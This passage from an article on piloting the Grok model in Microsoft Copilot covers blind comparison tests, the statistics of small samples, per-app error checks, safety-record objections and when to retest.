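3. Run each task in Copilot with Grok and again with the current model. Use the same account, wording and day, and a fresh copy of the file. Check the model menu each time.
4. Save the two results as A and B, tossing a coin to decide which is which. Someone who won't be judging keeps the key.
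5. Ask people who know the work to score both versions and choose the one they would rather use.
6. Open the key once all the scores are in.

The firm should test both models from the same account, because with two accounts one model might receive an email that the other doesn't. If staff normally use Auto, the firm should compare Grok with Auto. This shows whether Grok works better than what staff already use, even though Auto may use different models for different tasks.

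| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Count the errors, and record serious ones separately |
| Completeness | Count how many items on the prepared list are present |
| Tone | Pass or fail: could this go to its intended reader as it stands? |
| Editing time | Minutes of work before the document is ready to use |

Editing time is the hardest to measure fairly, because someone who has just corrected version A already knows most of the answers for version B. It is better to have two editors each correct one version, and to alternate which editor gets Grok's.

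Another AI model could miss what matters when judging Grok's work, though using one would save time. Laban and colleagues compared general-purpose measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, with their own detailed scoring for each type of document, and found that the general measures captured at most 25% of the variation in those scores. A firm can, however, test Grok without any judges by using the researchers' reversible edits. For example, it could ask Grok to split an expense list by department, start a new chat to merge the parts in date order, and compare the result with the original.

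The firm should also decide beforehand what result would justify keeping Grok on. Grok is an optional extra, so it doesn't have to beat the current model at everything. It might be enough that it makes serious errors no more often and clearly saves time on one common job. If the firm picks that job only after seeing the scores, it should confirm the result on new tasks, since one category will often look good by chance. It should also check the results on important tasks separately, because Zhou and colleagues found that the model with the highest average score wasn't necessarily the best on the most valuable work.

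### What the numbers can show

If the judges prefer Grok on 26 of the 40 tasks, or 65%, another 40 tasks of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure. The typical chance error is the square root of (0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 40, where 0.65 is the share of tasks that favoured Grok and 0.35 is the share that didn't. This comes to about 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points. Going about twice that far on either side of 65% gives a range from 50% to 80%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives 49.5% to 77.9%.

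This range is called a 95% interval because a range calculated this way will contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests. A true rate of 50%, which would mean that the judges had no overall preference, lies just inside it. A fair coin tossed 40 times would split 26 to 14, or more unevenly, about 8% of the time. Grok is probably ahead, but this isn't certain.

| Judges prefer Grok on | Share | 95% interval |
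|---|---|---|
| 10 of 16 tasks | 62.5% | 39% to 82% |
| 26 of 40 tasks | 65% | 50% to 78% |
| 52 of 80 tasks | 65% | 54% to 75% |

The top row shows a possible result if the firm looked only at its 16 Excel tasks. That result is compatible with a clear preference for either model. Large tests can also fail to separate two models. Lv and colleagues used 200 tasks and couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 was better.

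Using three judges per task makes the verdicts steadier, but the sample is still 40 tasks, so the firm should count only the majority verdict on each. It should exclude ties from the calculation and report how many there were. It should also fix the number of tasks in advance, because adding more until Grok pulls ahead makes a lucky run look like a real lead.

The same reasoning applies to editing time. Suppose Grok's drafts take two minutes less to correct on average, and the difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of six minutes. Dividing six by the square root of 40, the number of tasks, gives a typical chance error of 0.95 minutes. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 minutes, so the saving is probably real but may be too small to matter.

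Rare faults need a different calculation. Suppose the firm checks 100 of Grok's replies and finds no lapse in tone. If the true rate of lapses were 3%, the chance of 100 clean replies in a row would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. That is unlikely but possible, so the test can't rule out a rate of about 3%. Dividing three by the number of clean replies gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

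For the firm in the earlier example, with 5,000 requests a day, a 3% rate would mean 150 lapses a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 replies with no lapses, which is more than most firms will want to read. The same shortcut applies to serious errors. If 40 tasks produce none, the true rate could still be about 7%, so documents still need checking before they go out, even after a good test result.

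### Signs of failure in each app

The most harmful errors are often in documents that look finished. These invented examples show one such error for each app, with a check that takes a few minutes.

| App | What goes wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Excel | Costs are $40,000 a month, but the total covers only eleven months and shows $440,000 instead of $480,000 | Add $1,000,000 to the last month. The total should rise by exactly that amount. Then undo the change |
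| Word | A briefing cites a report that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't support the sentence | Open every cited source and find the passage. Trace names, dates and figures to the original files |
| PowerPoint | The source says complaints fell in three of five regions, and the slide says "Complaints fell across all regions" | Next to each heading and figure, note the page of the source that supports it |

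In Excel, displaying the formulas instead of their results also helps, because it shows where Copilot typed in a number instead of calculating it. Charts need a separate check. Lv and colleagues describe a workbook that lost 13 of the 100 points for mistakes in the chart, even though every formula was right.

Word's Compare command lists the differences between the original document and the edited one. It is the best protection against the silent damage that Laban and colleagues found, because it also shows changes to paragraphs that nobody asked Copilot to edit. A reviewer should also check the formatting beyond the first page, since a model may format the first paragraph correctly and miss the rest.

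Someone who knows the report should list its main points before seeing the slides, because checking each slide against the source won't reveal what the presentation leaves out. Running the slide show is also worthwhile, because models in the exam study were weakest at animations and graphics.

### The case against enabling Grok

A firm may reasonably decide against Grok even if it does well in the test. The most serious objection is SpaceXAI's safety record, especially the scandal over sexualised fake pictures that people made with Grok's image tools from late 2025. buckleyPLANET links to an article whose headline gives a rate of 6,700 "nudifying" images an hour. X first responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers.

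Authorities in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations. An investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, so a firm that gives weight to these cases should check the outcome or current status of each. According to buckleyPLANET, Grok carries more "trust baggage" than any other leading model, and Claude is the safer default for businesses. Anderson was also sceptical, writing in a headline that the fit between Grok and Copilot "still feels off".

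The scandal concerned a different product and a different function. Windows Central argues that Grok works under Microsoft's instructions and safeguards in Copilot. None of the known accounts of the preview mentions Grok making images. The Grok model that Microsoft offered in Copilot Studio in February was text-only, according to the notice that Pupuweb reposted. If the same is true in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, nobody can use Grok there to undress a person in a photograph. But Microsoft hasn't confirmed that Grok is text-only in the preview, and image generation would be most useful in PowerPoint.

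This reply is convincing about images but weaker about text. The antisemitic posts of July 2025 were text, and Microsoft had safety concerns about Grok 4 the following month, before the image scandal. Microsoft's controls in Office and the user's review of each draft reduce the risk, but SpaceXAI still trains the model and decides what to fix before releasing it. Its handling of the image tools is evidence about that judgement, even for a firm that will never use Grok to make images.

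Some objections don't depend on what Grok writes. A children's charity may not want to explain to its donors why it uses this supplier. That is a legitimate reason to leave Grok off, even if Grok does well in a blind test.

For most other firms, the scandal is a weak reason to expect bad budgets or reports from Grok. A stronger practical objection is that nobody has yet shown that Grok does office work better than GPT or Claude, and turning it on means another company handles the firm's files. A firm that tests Grok and finds no clear benefit loses little by turning it off.

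### When to test again

A test result applies only to the versions the firm tested. Since the menu doesn't show which version of Grok is running, the firm needs its own way to notice a change. It can rerun ten of the test tasks every month on the same files. Replies differ a little each time even when the model hasn't changed, so the firm should run each task three times at the start to see how much variation is normal.

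Ten tasks will reveal only large changes, such as replies half as long as before or a formula task that Grok no longer completes. Unfinished work deserves particular attention because, according to Quintet, Musk said when he delayed Grok 4.7 that it "still gives up on hard tasks (that it can do!) too early".

A full retest makes sense after any of these events:

- The monthly tasks show a clear change, or several users report the same new fault.
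- Microsoft or SpaceXAI announces a new version of Grok for Copilot.
- Microsoft changes how Copilot edits documents, or lets Grok make images.
- The model that Grok was compared with changes. A newer GPT or Claude could remove an advantage that Grok had in the first test.
- The firm wants to use Grok for a more sensitive kind of work.

If the data terms change or a new safety incident occurs, the firm's legal and security staff need to make a new decision. Repeating the 40 tasks wouldn't help in either case.

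### What Microsoft will weigh

Quintet reports that Microsoft's decision on extending Grok to more of Copilot will depend on customer feedback, usage and fit with the product. Shintaku is more optimistic and writes of an "intent" to offer Grok more widely as Microsoft studies how customers use it. He adds that Copilot Chat has to wait for an evaluation of use cases. Microsoft hasn't published the level of usage or satisfaction it wants to see or explained what it means by fit.

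Customers should use different criteria from these. Usage shows that people chose Grok, perhaps out of curiosity, and may include a firm's 40 test requests even if the firm then turns Grok off. Feedback, like the earlier ratings of Copilot's editing features, shows only whether people liked a reply. If Microsoft brings Grok to Copilot Chat, firms shouldn't treat the decision as evidence that Grok's figures are right. Firms that find errors in their own tests can make the feedback Microsoft receives more useful by reporting them.
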